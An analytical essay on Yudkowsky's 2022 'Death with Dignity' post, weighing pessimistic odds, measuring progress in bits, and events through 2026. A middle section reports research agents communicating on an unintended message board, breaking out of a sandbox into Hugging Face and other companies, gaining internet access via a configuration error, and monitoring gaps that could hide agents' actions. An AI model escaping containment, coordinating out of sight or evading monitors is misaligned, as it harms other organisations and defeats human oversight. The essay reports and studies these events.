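Yudkowsky also thought that the schemes were much less likely to work than they seemed. He compared alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where untested designs nearly always fail for reasons that nobody foresaw. He guessed that a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seemed 40% likely to work had a 0% chance. These guesses are consistent if unforeseen problems subtract a fixed number of bits, rather than halving every probability.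 If "certain" means 99%, a fall to 50% divides the odds by 99. Dividing the odds at 40% by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, which is close to Yudkowsky's 0%, a figure he uses loosely.

Nobody has measured such a penalty, though, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that when a technique doesn't solve a problem at once, Yudkowsky is too quick to conclude that research on it won't help. An objection to one version of a method doesn't rule out better versions that later researchers will invent. Christiano also thinks MIRI's failures are weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and established fields routinely solve problems that MIRI could not.

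Finally, desperate schemes do damage when the assumption behind them is false. They use up money and people that could have improved humanity's general position, and Yudkowsky thought they were usually harmful in themselves, because the people who invent them brush off counterarguments. Suppose an assumption has a 10% chance of being true, in which case a scheme based on it gives humanity a 20% chance of survival. If the assumption is false, the scheme ruins a 3% chance that humanity would otherwise have had through some unforeseen opening. Pursuing the scheme then gives a 2% chance of survival, while leaving it alone gives at least 2.7%. The damage is worse if several groups pursue different schemes and each ruins the others' chances.

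Lying to the public, or breaking some other ethical rule to save the world, fails for the same reasons. The breach does harm whatever happens, but it helps only if the plan works as its author imagines. Lies also use up the trust people would need to act together on almost any miracle.

### Do bad surprises outnumber good ones?

In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky warned that surprises in a hard project tend to make it harder. When engineers are fundamentally wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. But he also described himself as a Bayesian who doesn't update in a predictable direction. If he expected mostly bad news, it might seem that he should already have lowered his estimate until good and bad news were equally likely.

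*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that consistency only requires the expected changes in a forecast to average out to zero. They can be lopsided, with many small moves one way and a few large ones the other way. Someone forecasting whether a war will break out before a certain date should expect to lower the estimate a little on most days, because time is passing, and to raise it sharply if fighting starts. Someone who gave French president Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election might go up to 63% on favorable news and down to 54% on unfavorable news. For 60% to be the right estimate now, favorable news has to be twice as likely as unfavorable news.

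A pessimist's expectations should be lopsided in the same way. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of survival might expect a 90% chance that the next year's news will lower that estimate to 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it will raise it to 5.5%. The average is still 1%, even though bad surprises are nine times as common as good ones. On this reading, Yudkowsky's claim is consistent, and a miracle is one of the rare large moves upward. But the reading fits badly with a remark that Lewis quotes from Facebook, in which Yudkowsky mocked people who update slowly in predictable directions and wanted his own beliefs to follow a random walk, "like a sane person with self-respect". If the reading is right, a sane person's beliefs could also drift steadily toward doom.

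The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival must therefore see at most a one in 500 chance of ever considering survival as likely as not. Similarly, a pessimist who sees a 5% chance of a miracle that would make survival an even bet must, to be consistent, put the overall chance of survival at 2.5% or more.

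Yudkowsky may instead have meant that surprises are usually bad compared with a plan, not compared with a careful estimate. A rocket flies only if thousands of parts work, so most errors in its design hurt it. People who judge alignment only by the problems they can already see should expect it to turn out harder than it looks. He seems to have had this in mind when he predicted more bad news and added that good Bayesians already knew it was coming. But then their estimates already include it, and someone who lowers a 1% estimate again because surprises are usually bad counts the same reason twice.

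The rocket comparison also applies less well to Yudkowsky's own argument. His case for doom has many steps, and an error in one of them could make survival easier, just as an error in a rocket's design makes success harder. In the 2021 discussion, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity AI systems needed to learn general skills, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. But this also made it more plausible to him that AI could remain somewhat above human ability for a while before it improved itself explosively. Although he was not sure that this helped, the surprise had changed his model in both directions, so counting it only as a bad one would leave out part of what he learned.

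### What preparing for anything recommends

It is hard to prepare for something when you don't know what it is. After the April 2022 post, one reader complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly all alignment research without telling researchers what to do instead. Bensinger's recommendations in reply were fairly concrete:

- Help people who work on the problem to think more clearly, through honest discussion and better models of the important parts of the world.
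- Help machine-learning researchers and other scientists to understand the situation.
- Find out why people disagree about AI risk, and settle the largest disagreements.
- Try to solve alignment, especially by new methods. He thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody could see how trained models worked, so researchers should either learn to read them or find other ways of building AI that produce more readable ones.
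- List the more plausible miracles, work out what evidence would quickly show that one was happening, and plan what to do then.
- Build teams that could take advantage of a miracle. For example, Redwood Research, a small alignment organization founded in 2021, could become world-class at running machine-learning experiments before anyone knows which experiments will matter.

He added that people could help indirectly, for instance by recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently.

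An optimist could agree with most of this list. That is a weakness if the list is supposed to follow from near-certain doom, but an advantage if people with different estimates have to work together. The item about listing miracles comes closest to being specific to Yudkowsky's view. It is also a useful compromise between ignoring possible miracles and betting on one of them. For instance, researchers could decide now what result would convince them that a limited AI was doing useful alignment research safely, and which of their projects they would drop to follow it up.

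The advice is less helpful for choosing between projects. When someone on a forum asked how humanity could die with more dignity in practice, one person suggested studying how to transfer knowledge from AI systems to people, so that the best human go players could learn enough from go programs to beat them. Others suggested spending at least $1 billion on AI safety, augmenting human intelligence, and, presumably as a joke, fixing the user interface of a conference app. All but the last could be worthwhile, but ranking them would require estimating how much each one would improve people's ability to use miracles that nobody has described.

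The items can also conflict. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy about the techniques that make AI more capable and openness about the danger. This division is reasonable, but a discovery about how trained models work could belong on either side. If the miracle is an idea that many outside researchers need to test, a group that has learned to keep everything secret will be badly prepared for it.

### Knowing which assumptions are necessary

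Ladish wrote his response partly because he thought people were not trying hard enough to find good plans. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and plays as if one of them will come up next. This resembles acting as if a scheme will work, and an imagined question in his essay asks whether it encourages people to condition on "comfortable improbabilities". Ladish answered that it could, but advised against doing that. He distinguished assumptions that only make someone's favorite plan possible from things that must go right for humanity to survive. He thought any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, so it was legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely to come together in time.

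For example, suppose that survival requires a technical solution, companies willing to use it, and enough time to do so. A researcher choosing technical work can ignore the possibility that the companies won't cooperate, because in that case nobody survives whatever the researcher does. But the argument "we're dead anyway if not" is valid only when there is no other route to survival. A researcher who assumes that companies will have ten years to apply a solution may reject a cruder method that would have worked in one year.

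The commenter Joe Collman replied that people in real life, unlike players of Magic, do not know their outs. He warned readers not to assume that the outs they know about are a large share of all outs. People who believe they are playing to win could ruin opportunities they never noticed. They can assume that no one on Earth will find another approach simply by failing to ask whether anyone might. Another commenter added that outs are very hard to identify in even slightly more complicated games. If one of a player's outs is that the next few turns will go better than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than staking everything on a particular card.

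The reply weakens Ladish's distinction, because nobody can say that something is necessary for every route to survival without knowing all the routes. Bensinger's recommendation about readable models contained two routes, so neither reading today's models nor building more readable ones is strictly necessary. The requirements that seem safest to call necessary are very general, such as having people who would recognize a solution if they saw one. A third commenter compared this kind of work to tidying up code when you don't know where the bugs are. That is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's preparation on the mainline, and Ladish agreed that finding outs was not really a different task from increasing dignity. He knew of no outs himself, but he was working on things that one might require and hoping that somebody would find one.

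Even a real out may not be worth taking. One commenter noted that the best play in a card game is the one most likely to win, because a bad win is better than any loss, but that this isn't true in life. A drastic action that causes great suffering might be justified if it improves humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but not if it does so by 0.02%. Someone who asks only which out is best will choose the action in both cases.

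## Has anything since 2022 gone better than the pessimists expected?

In the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky also predicted how people would behave in the years before a catastrophe. He expected managers to carry on after a warning, rivals to cancel out any one company's restraint, and the public to prefer more comforting voices. He expected research into how neural networks work to produce, at best, a speculative alarm. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check all four expectations, although none of it came from an AI capable of destroying humanity.

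### What managers did after a break-in

The nearest real case to Yudkowsky's imagined warning at DeepMind began at OpenAI in May and June 2026, when the company started training several research models that it did not intend to release, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes, which restrict what code a model can run and whether it can affect the outside world. It meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but a message board emerged on which they could communicate. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the agents had access to the board for months and that OpenAI noticed only after they had attacked another company. In that attack, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, which Fortune's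 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

Up to that point, events had gone worse than in Yudkowsky's scene, where somebody notices a signal before the system does harm. But the managers did not carry on. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

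OpenAI also adopted a rule for cases where its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. This reverses the reasoning of the managers Yudkowsky describes, who treat uncertainty as permission to continue.

In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

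None of this is quite the test Yudkowsky had in mind. A break-in at another company is much harder to explain away than an ambiguous reading from inside a network, so the pauses don't show what managers would do with weaker evidence. The pauses were also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after it had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A pessimist would answer that such work is useful only as long as the agents report every way out they find.

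The hardest part of the imagined scene is when the managers ask what they should do and nobody knows. OpenAI did have things to do, but most of them limit the damage a misbehaving model can cause. It also promised to train models to be more honest and to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It described keeping increasingly capable systems aligned as a challenge the whole field still had to address. In Yudkowsky's terms, the company gained time and better containment, and it resumed work before anyone had solved the problem behind the warning.

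### Reading the inside of a model

The forecast about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has held up somewhat less well. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

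A signal from inside a network can therefore lead people to stop a training run, which is more than Yudkowsky allowed for. But classifiers usually detect only what they were trained to recognize. They don't read a model's plans, and nobody knows whether they would catch a deception unlike their training examples. Their coverage has also had gaps. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

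OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Counting only the improvements in detection would leave out how much of this activity there was to detect.

### Whether rivals made restraint pointless

In February 2026, Anthropic behaved much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had earlier said that stopping the technology was impossible because geopolitical adversaries would build it anyway and even a slight slowdown would face opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital.

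By late summer the mood had changed, and a public letter had called on developers to prepare for "pacing the frontier," or slowing the most advanced work. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a motor race under a caution flag, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier," and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost immediately.

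On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, from November until at least January. He insisted that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later models. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human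 intelligence. Regulators or companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved.

This is the strongest evidence against the 2022 post. A leading company held back without an accident forcing it to, and its closest rival responded by proposing limits instead of speeding up. But Lotz describes Anthropic as being at the forefront of development, so the delay is consistent with the February policy of pausing only when ahead, and it is little evidence of what a company in third place would do. Six weeks is also short compared with the year or so that Yudkowsky thought Facebook would need to catch up, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

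Other companies and governments had not joined the agreement between the laboratories. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, and President Trump was skeptical. The United States and China set up a channel for discussing AI incidents in September, but it does not limit anyone's training. Competition law is another obstacle, because a court might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the same article, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei concluded that only a law could bind everybody. He proposed outside testing of models, independent assessors working inside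 the companies, and limits on AI systems improving themselves, with a regulator able to ban dangerous releases.

Another, less flattering explanation for the restraint is financial. Each new model costs far more than the last, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that slowing down would make it easier for investors to see how the laboratories could become profitable. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise is weak evidence for his argument, because a broker issued a favorable rating the same day and the company also joined a major stock index. But if slowing down is profitable, competition is less of an obstacle than Yudkowsky assumed, whatever the companies' motives.

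### Who listened, and what MIRI did about it

Yudkowsky's prediction that few people would listen was the first to fail. In 2023 *TIME* published his call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

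The same year, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, MIRI researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. MIRI concluded that the situation looked bleak, but a little less bleak than a year earlier because of the public conversation. That change was a modest example of what the pessimists call a miracle, meaning a helpful surprise, and Yudkowsky had told readers not to expect one from public opinion.

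After its research push failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In 2023 it moved policy and communications ahead of research, and it announced the change in early 2024. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not accept one yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew. MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

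In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what use a delay would be if everybody died at the end of it. By 2024 he and Soares thought humanity should use a delay to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They thought people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt it at all. Commenters on the announcement were doubtful, because such enhancement seemed decades away and a halt might be too fragile to last that long.

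One MIRI staff member dissented from the change in a footnote. They thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, especially on safety standards, and they expected more from influencing decision makers in the laboratories than from regulation over the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, that forecast looks fairly good. The slowdowns of 2026 came from the companies, and Amodei was still asking for a federal law. There is no evidence, however, that MIRI's research or campaigning caused the slowdowns.

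MIRI then adopted a blunt communications strategy, aiming to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic because it believed policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everybody's death. It chose not to organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. It also planned a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An employee called the book a "slam dunk" in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, but gave no measure of its effect. Clara Collier, reviewing it for *Asterisk*, found it less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. MIRI (2025) still described its mission in terms of the 2024 shift and thought that trends in the field pointed increasingly to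 disaster.

By September 2026 the audience for warnings about AI had grown again. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington alert to the possible risks of AI. MIRI had less reason to be pleased with what this audience was hearing, because Amodei said the right choices could make the risks very small, while MIRI said nothing short of a worldwide shutdown would be enough.

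### Scoring three events in bits

Christiano hoped that people with very different estimates of humanity's chance of survival could agree on how many bits an event was worth. Each person's figure is the base-2 logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if humanity survives divided by its probability if humanity doesn't.

Suppose a pessimist initially puts the chance of survival at 1% and an optimist puts it at 80%. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

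The first event is the release of GPT-4. The pessimist, struck by its power, thinks such simple methods had a 20% chance of producing so capable a system if alignment turns out to be manageable and a 30% chance if it doesn't, which makes the release worth −0.58 bits. The optimist notices that GPT-4 mostly does what people ask. One commenter on MIRI's strategy thought that MIRI's old parables, about a machine that grants its owner's wishes with disastrous results, had not prepared anyone for such helpful software. If such obedience had a 60% chance in surviving worlds and a 30% chance in doomed ones, the same release is worth +1 bit.

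The second event is the Hugging Face break-in. It showed that agents trained by current methods will do such things, and it happened early enough for people to react. The pessimist expected the behavior, giving it a 90% chance in doomed worlds and 60% in surviving ones, and so loses 0.58 bits. The optimist was surprised, having given it 50% and 10%, and loses 2.32 bits. If both think that an early and survivable incident, given the behavior, is twice as likely in surviving worlds, each gets one bit back. The pessimist ends up 0.42 bits better off, and the optimist 1.32 bits worse off.

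The third event is Anthropic's delay. The pessimist, who hardly expected it, gives it a 60% chance in worlds that survive and a 30% chance in worlds that don't. The optimist gives it 80% and 60%.

| Event | Pessimist, starting at 1% | Optimist, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4 | −0.58 bits, to 0.7% | +1 bit, to 88.9% |
| Hugging Face break-in | +0.42 bits, to 1.3% | −1.32 bits, to 61.5% |
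| Anthropic's delay | +1 bit, to 2.0% | +0.42 bits, to 84.2% |

The two disagree about whether the first two events were good or bad news, and other people could dispute the third. MIRI worried in 2024 that ordinary politics would turn strong laws into ineffective compromises. Someone who thinks voluntary delays reduce the pressure for a binding agreement might give Anthropic's announcement a 24% chance in surviving worlds and 30% in doomed ones, which makes it slightly bad news, at −0.32 bits.

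Adding up the columns would be wrong because it would assume that the events are independent once the outcome is fixed, and the summer's break-ins probably helped make a delay in November acceptable. The scores also measure evidence, not credit. OpenAI earns no dignity for having had an accident that taught people something, but it might earn some for its new monitoring, compared with an OpenAI that had the same accident and changed nothing.

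thezvi's account of the break-in fits the middle row. He thought that people who had become far more alarmed were right to, given what they had previously believed about alignment and about supervision at the laboratories. The pessimists had less to revise.

### Can a prediction of doom turn out wrong?

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argued that predictions of AI doom cannot be falsified. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had made the same complaint. The commenter put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI put it above 80% if nobody halts development. The commenter found MIRI's arguments hard to pin down because they rely on analogies, and wrote that anyone whose model supports such sweeping claims with high confidence should be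 able to use it to make new, checkable predictions about the years before extinction. As far as the commenter knew, MIRI had made no major prediction in 20 years that events had confirmed.

The usual reply is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Climate scientists can make some predictions about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. The MIRI employee who praised the book used the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can't foresee its moves, but they know it will win.

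Another commenter agreed that a theory needn't predict everything along the way, but said it should predict something. A forecast of the climate in 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky. Someone replied that Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that flight was possible, without knowing what an aircraft would look like. This supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, which few of the critics deny, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everybody. The chess example has a similar weakness, because people's trust that Stockfish will win comes from the many games it has already won.

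The critics also point to predictions that went wrong. Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program by hand, and for years he was skeptical of neural networks, which he has admitted was a mistake. The MIRI employee answered that the choice of technology never mattered to the main argument, which is that any system powerful enough to do what people want will be very hard to make safe. The employee added that growing networks instead of designing them only makes this harder. A critic replied that the entire question is whether deep learning resembles human thinking closely enough to be safe. The critic has the stronger argument, at least against an estimate as high as 99.5%, which is justified only if the technology makes almost no difference.

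The employee also claimed some successes. MIRI had warned for years about deception, systems that exploit flaws in their goals, and unintended drives, and the employee thought these were now appearing. The break-ins of 2026 support that claim, but if misbehavior counts as evidence for a theory, good behavior has to count against it. The pessimist in the table gave misbehaving agents a 90% chance in doomed worlds and 60% in surviving ones, which leaves well-behaved agents a 10% chance in doomed worlds and 40% in surviving ones. Seeing well-behaved agents should therefore have added two bits and raised a 1% chance of survival to 3.9%. A pessimist who would not have become more hopeful after seeing good behavior cannot count the break-ins as support.

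The charge is only partly right about the 2022 post as a whole. Yudkowsky did predict how managers, competitors and the public would behave, and events have contradicted some of what he wrote. But his central claim, that the first attempt to align a superintelligence will fail, can't be tested in the same way until somebody makes the attempt. Pessimists could still make their views easier to test by publishing, before the next generation of models, what they expect those models to do and how many bits they would concede if they were wrong.

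## Did the stance demoralize people or make failure more likely?

Telling alignment researchers that they will fail may change how hard they work, and therefore how likely they are to fail. Critics of the April 2022 post accused Yudkowsky of discouraging people who would otherwise have helped, and some feared that his pessimism would make the catastrophe more likely. These charges are separate, because a post could demoralize thousands of readers without changing humanity's odds if nothing they might have done would have made a difference.

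### What readers reported

In the best-known hostile comment, a reader opened with an obscenity and refused to adopt Yudkowsky's goal whatever the odds, because emotionally it amounted to giving up. The commenter did not expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a glorious future, and predicted that the post would push people toward "ineffective doomerism". Part of the complaint was that Yudkowsky had taught his readers the opposite attitude in his long Harry Potter novel, whose hero builds a rocket to escape from prison. At least two other people quoted the comment with approval.

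Other readers described distress. One said the post had brought them to tears. They thought guidance on living with the idea of doom would help AI researchers too, and guessed, without data, that the idea was badly hurting 10 to 40% of them. Another wrote that they could not face the facts without feeling terrible, and that they were going drinking. A third felt as if they were going crazy as they watched the post collect upvotes, and asked people to explain their votes.

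The post motivated some of the people who answered. One reader concluded from it, and from a report on an unsolved alignment problem, that nobody knew what to do, and finally decided to try to solve alignment. Another reacted the same way and was reorganizing their life. Several people upvoted the post because they valued candor, including one who put the chance of success at about 30% and thought Yudkowsky was wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader thanked Yudkowsky for his frankness and said they felt calmer.

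Bensinger thought that the hostile commenter and Yudkowsky had described two attitudes that suit different people. People who adopt the commenter's attitude risk losing sight of reality, and those who adopt Yudkowsky's risk losing motivation. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whatever worked for them, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future. Another reader argued that the framing could do little harm, because people who found it unhelpful would not use it. That argument applies to the framing but not to the estimate behind it, because a researcher who declines to think in terms of dignity still knows that somebody they respect expects them to fail.

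Ladish objected mainly to the phrase "dying with dignity". When he searched for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and it made him imagine a peaceful patient who is no longer fighting. He was very confident that the phrase was counterproductive for him, but not that his own alternative would suit people in general. Other readers proposed "die with honor", or the ancient soldier's choice of coming home with his shield or on it. One would have kept the whole post but replaced "dignity" with "heroism". None of these changes would have made the post less accurate, so any harm the phrase did was avoidable.

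Ladish also reported a case of demoralization that better phrasing would not have prevented. A leading alignment researcher told him they had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that everybody's plans would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure of its size. The report is secondhand and anonymous, but it concerns one of the few people whose work matters most to the field.

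Comments like these show that both reactions happened, but not how common either was, because people's reactions may affect whether they comment. If the post discouraged 400 readers and encouraged 100, and 1% of the discouraged and 5% of the encouraged said so, the discussion would contain four reports of discouragement and five of encouragement. Somebody who left the field in despair might not have commented at all. The comments also record how people felt within days of reading, and those who vowed to solve alignment may not have followed through.

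A year later, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* gathered resources for people trying to keep their wellbeing and sense of direction. It noted that many people had published emotional strategies for facing doom since Yudkowsky's post. The subject was clearly weighing on a good number of people, but those who write about coping are mostly still involved. To measure the effect on work, a study would have to follow the same researchers from before the post to well after it, including those who quit, and compare them with people who never read it.

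### Alarm and effort in a climate experiment

Researchers have tested in controlled experiments whether alarming messages make people act on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises that experts had suggested, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the exercises aimed to induce negative emotions about climate change.

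The researchers then asked participants how strongly they believed in climate change, how far they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. They also counted how many pages of a tedious task participants chose to complete, up to a maximum of eight. The task was to pick out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

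Inducing negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1% over the control group. The best exercise for belief raised it by only 2.3%, and the best for policy support raised it by only 2.6%. No exercise led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and four of them, including inducing negative emotions, seemed to reduce planting.

Part of that reduction may come from the study's design, because the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest and participants may have had limited time for the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for each exercise's length, five others appeared to increase planting, though inducing negative emotions still did not. Some of the reductions remained after the adjustment.

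The study gives some support to the suspicion that alarm produces more talk than work, and Yudkowsky's post certainly produced talk. But the comparison with alignment is loose. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested a single brief exercise on members of the public and measured the results within minutes, whereas alignment researchers choose a career and have usually heard the warnings before. Participants also knew that each page they finished would plant a tree. Nobody told them that the trees would almost certainly make no difference, which is the part of Yudkowsky's message that critics thought discouraging, so the experiment tested fear rather than hopelessness. It also measured an average effect, while the post's effect on alignment may depend on a few unusual people.

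A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), identified some strategies that worked better. Giving people feedback about their own carbon footprint failed, although environmental agencies promote it widely. This is a small reason to doubt that dignity points motivate people, since they are also a personal score. But dignity points measure a person's share of the remedy rather than their share of the blame, which may feel quite different.

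A climate activist from the protest group Scientist Rebellion commented under Yudkowsky's post that paralyzing depression had become a primary threat to their movement. The group now managed its members' mental health as a resource, with task forces, trainings and videos, and asked members which kinds of useful work they could keep up for another decade. The activist said this was working, and that the hope that makes people act did not require optimism.

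### A model in which despair confirms itself

Pessimism could make failure more likely if people work only when they think they have a reasonable chance. The summary *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* starts from the observation that people without such a chance often do nothing.

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how demoralization could feed on itself. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if nobody works on alignment, which is about ten bits short of even odds. For every 10% of able people who work on it, the odds improve by one bit. Everybody knows this, and each person works only if they expect the final chance to be above 10%.

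| Share of able people expected to work | Resulting chance of survival | Is that enough to make people work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | No |
| 30% | 0.8% | No |
| 60% | 6.0% | No |
| 70% | 11.4% | Yes |
| Everyone | 50.6% | Yes |

If people expect fewer than about 68% of the others to work, they conclude that the chance of survival is below 10% and stay home, which makes the chance 0.1%. If they expect more than 68% to work, they all work, and the chance is 50.6%. Either expectation proves correct. A respected person who announced that the chance was 0.1% could therefore make the forecast come true by convincing people to stay home.

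Somebody who works for bits escapes this loop. They ask only whether their work adds bits, not whether the final chance exceeds 10%, and in this model it adds the same number whatever the others do. If 30% of people think this way, the chance of survival in the despairing outcome is 0.8% instead of 0.1%. The remaining people are also easier to bring in, because only about 54% of them have to expect one another to work. If 70% of people work for bits, the chance exceeds 10% without anyone else, so everybody joins and the despairing outcome disappears. On this point, Yudkowsky's proposal remedies the harm that critics said the post would do.

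Measuring progress in log-odds can prevent demoralization only in people who can find work that adds bits. When a reader asked Yudkowsky what advice he had for someone entering the field so late, he replied that he had none at the moment and that it wasn't clear to him what made a difference. That answer may have been more discouraging than his estimate of the odds. A newcomer who accepts a 0.1% chance of survival can still work to add bits, but not if even the inventor of the unit can't say which work would add them.

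People who decide by percentage points may also decline to work because few others are working, if they weigh the gain against their own comfort. In the model, the first tenth of people to work adds 0.1 points and the last tenth adds nearly 17, so each person's work is worth more when many others are already working. The earlier argument that even a tiny gain is worth a career when billions of lives depend on it would give them a reason to work anyway.

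The charge fails if even full effort would leave the chance of survival near zero. Suppose each tenth of people who work adds only a tenth of a bit to the log-odds. If everybody works, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, so people who will work only if the chance is at least 10% will never get it, and believing in a 10% chance can't make it true. Telling them that the chance is 50% would make them work until they found out that it was false. For a belief in a 10% chance to come true in this model, full effort has to multiply the odds by about 111, or add 6.8 bits. If the starting chance is one in 100 million, it has to add more than 23 bits.

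Whether pessimism is self-fulfilling depends on how hard alignment is. Critics can consistently accuse Yudkowsky of making failure more likely if they believe a determined field could solve the problem, but not if they agree with him about the difficulty. The accusation assumes he was wrong about the difficulty, so it is not independent evidence that he was.

The model probably overstates the strength of the loop because it gives everybody the same threshold. Suppose instead that a tenth of people work whatever the odds, another tenth work if the chance is at least 0.15%, the next tenth if it is at least 0.3%, and so on. The first group raises the chance to 0.2%, which brings in the second group. They raise it to 0.4%, which brings in the third, and this continues until everybody is working.

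In the model, everyone also believes the same estimate. Some readers deferred to Yudkowsky, and one wrote that they would adopt his and MIRI's view of the most likely scenario. Others, such as the reader at 30%, kept their own estimates. Another commenter, who had been very pessimistic when they entered the field, said a little more doom would not make them give up.

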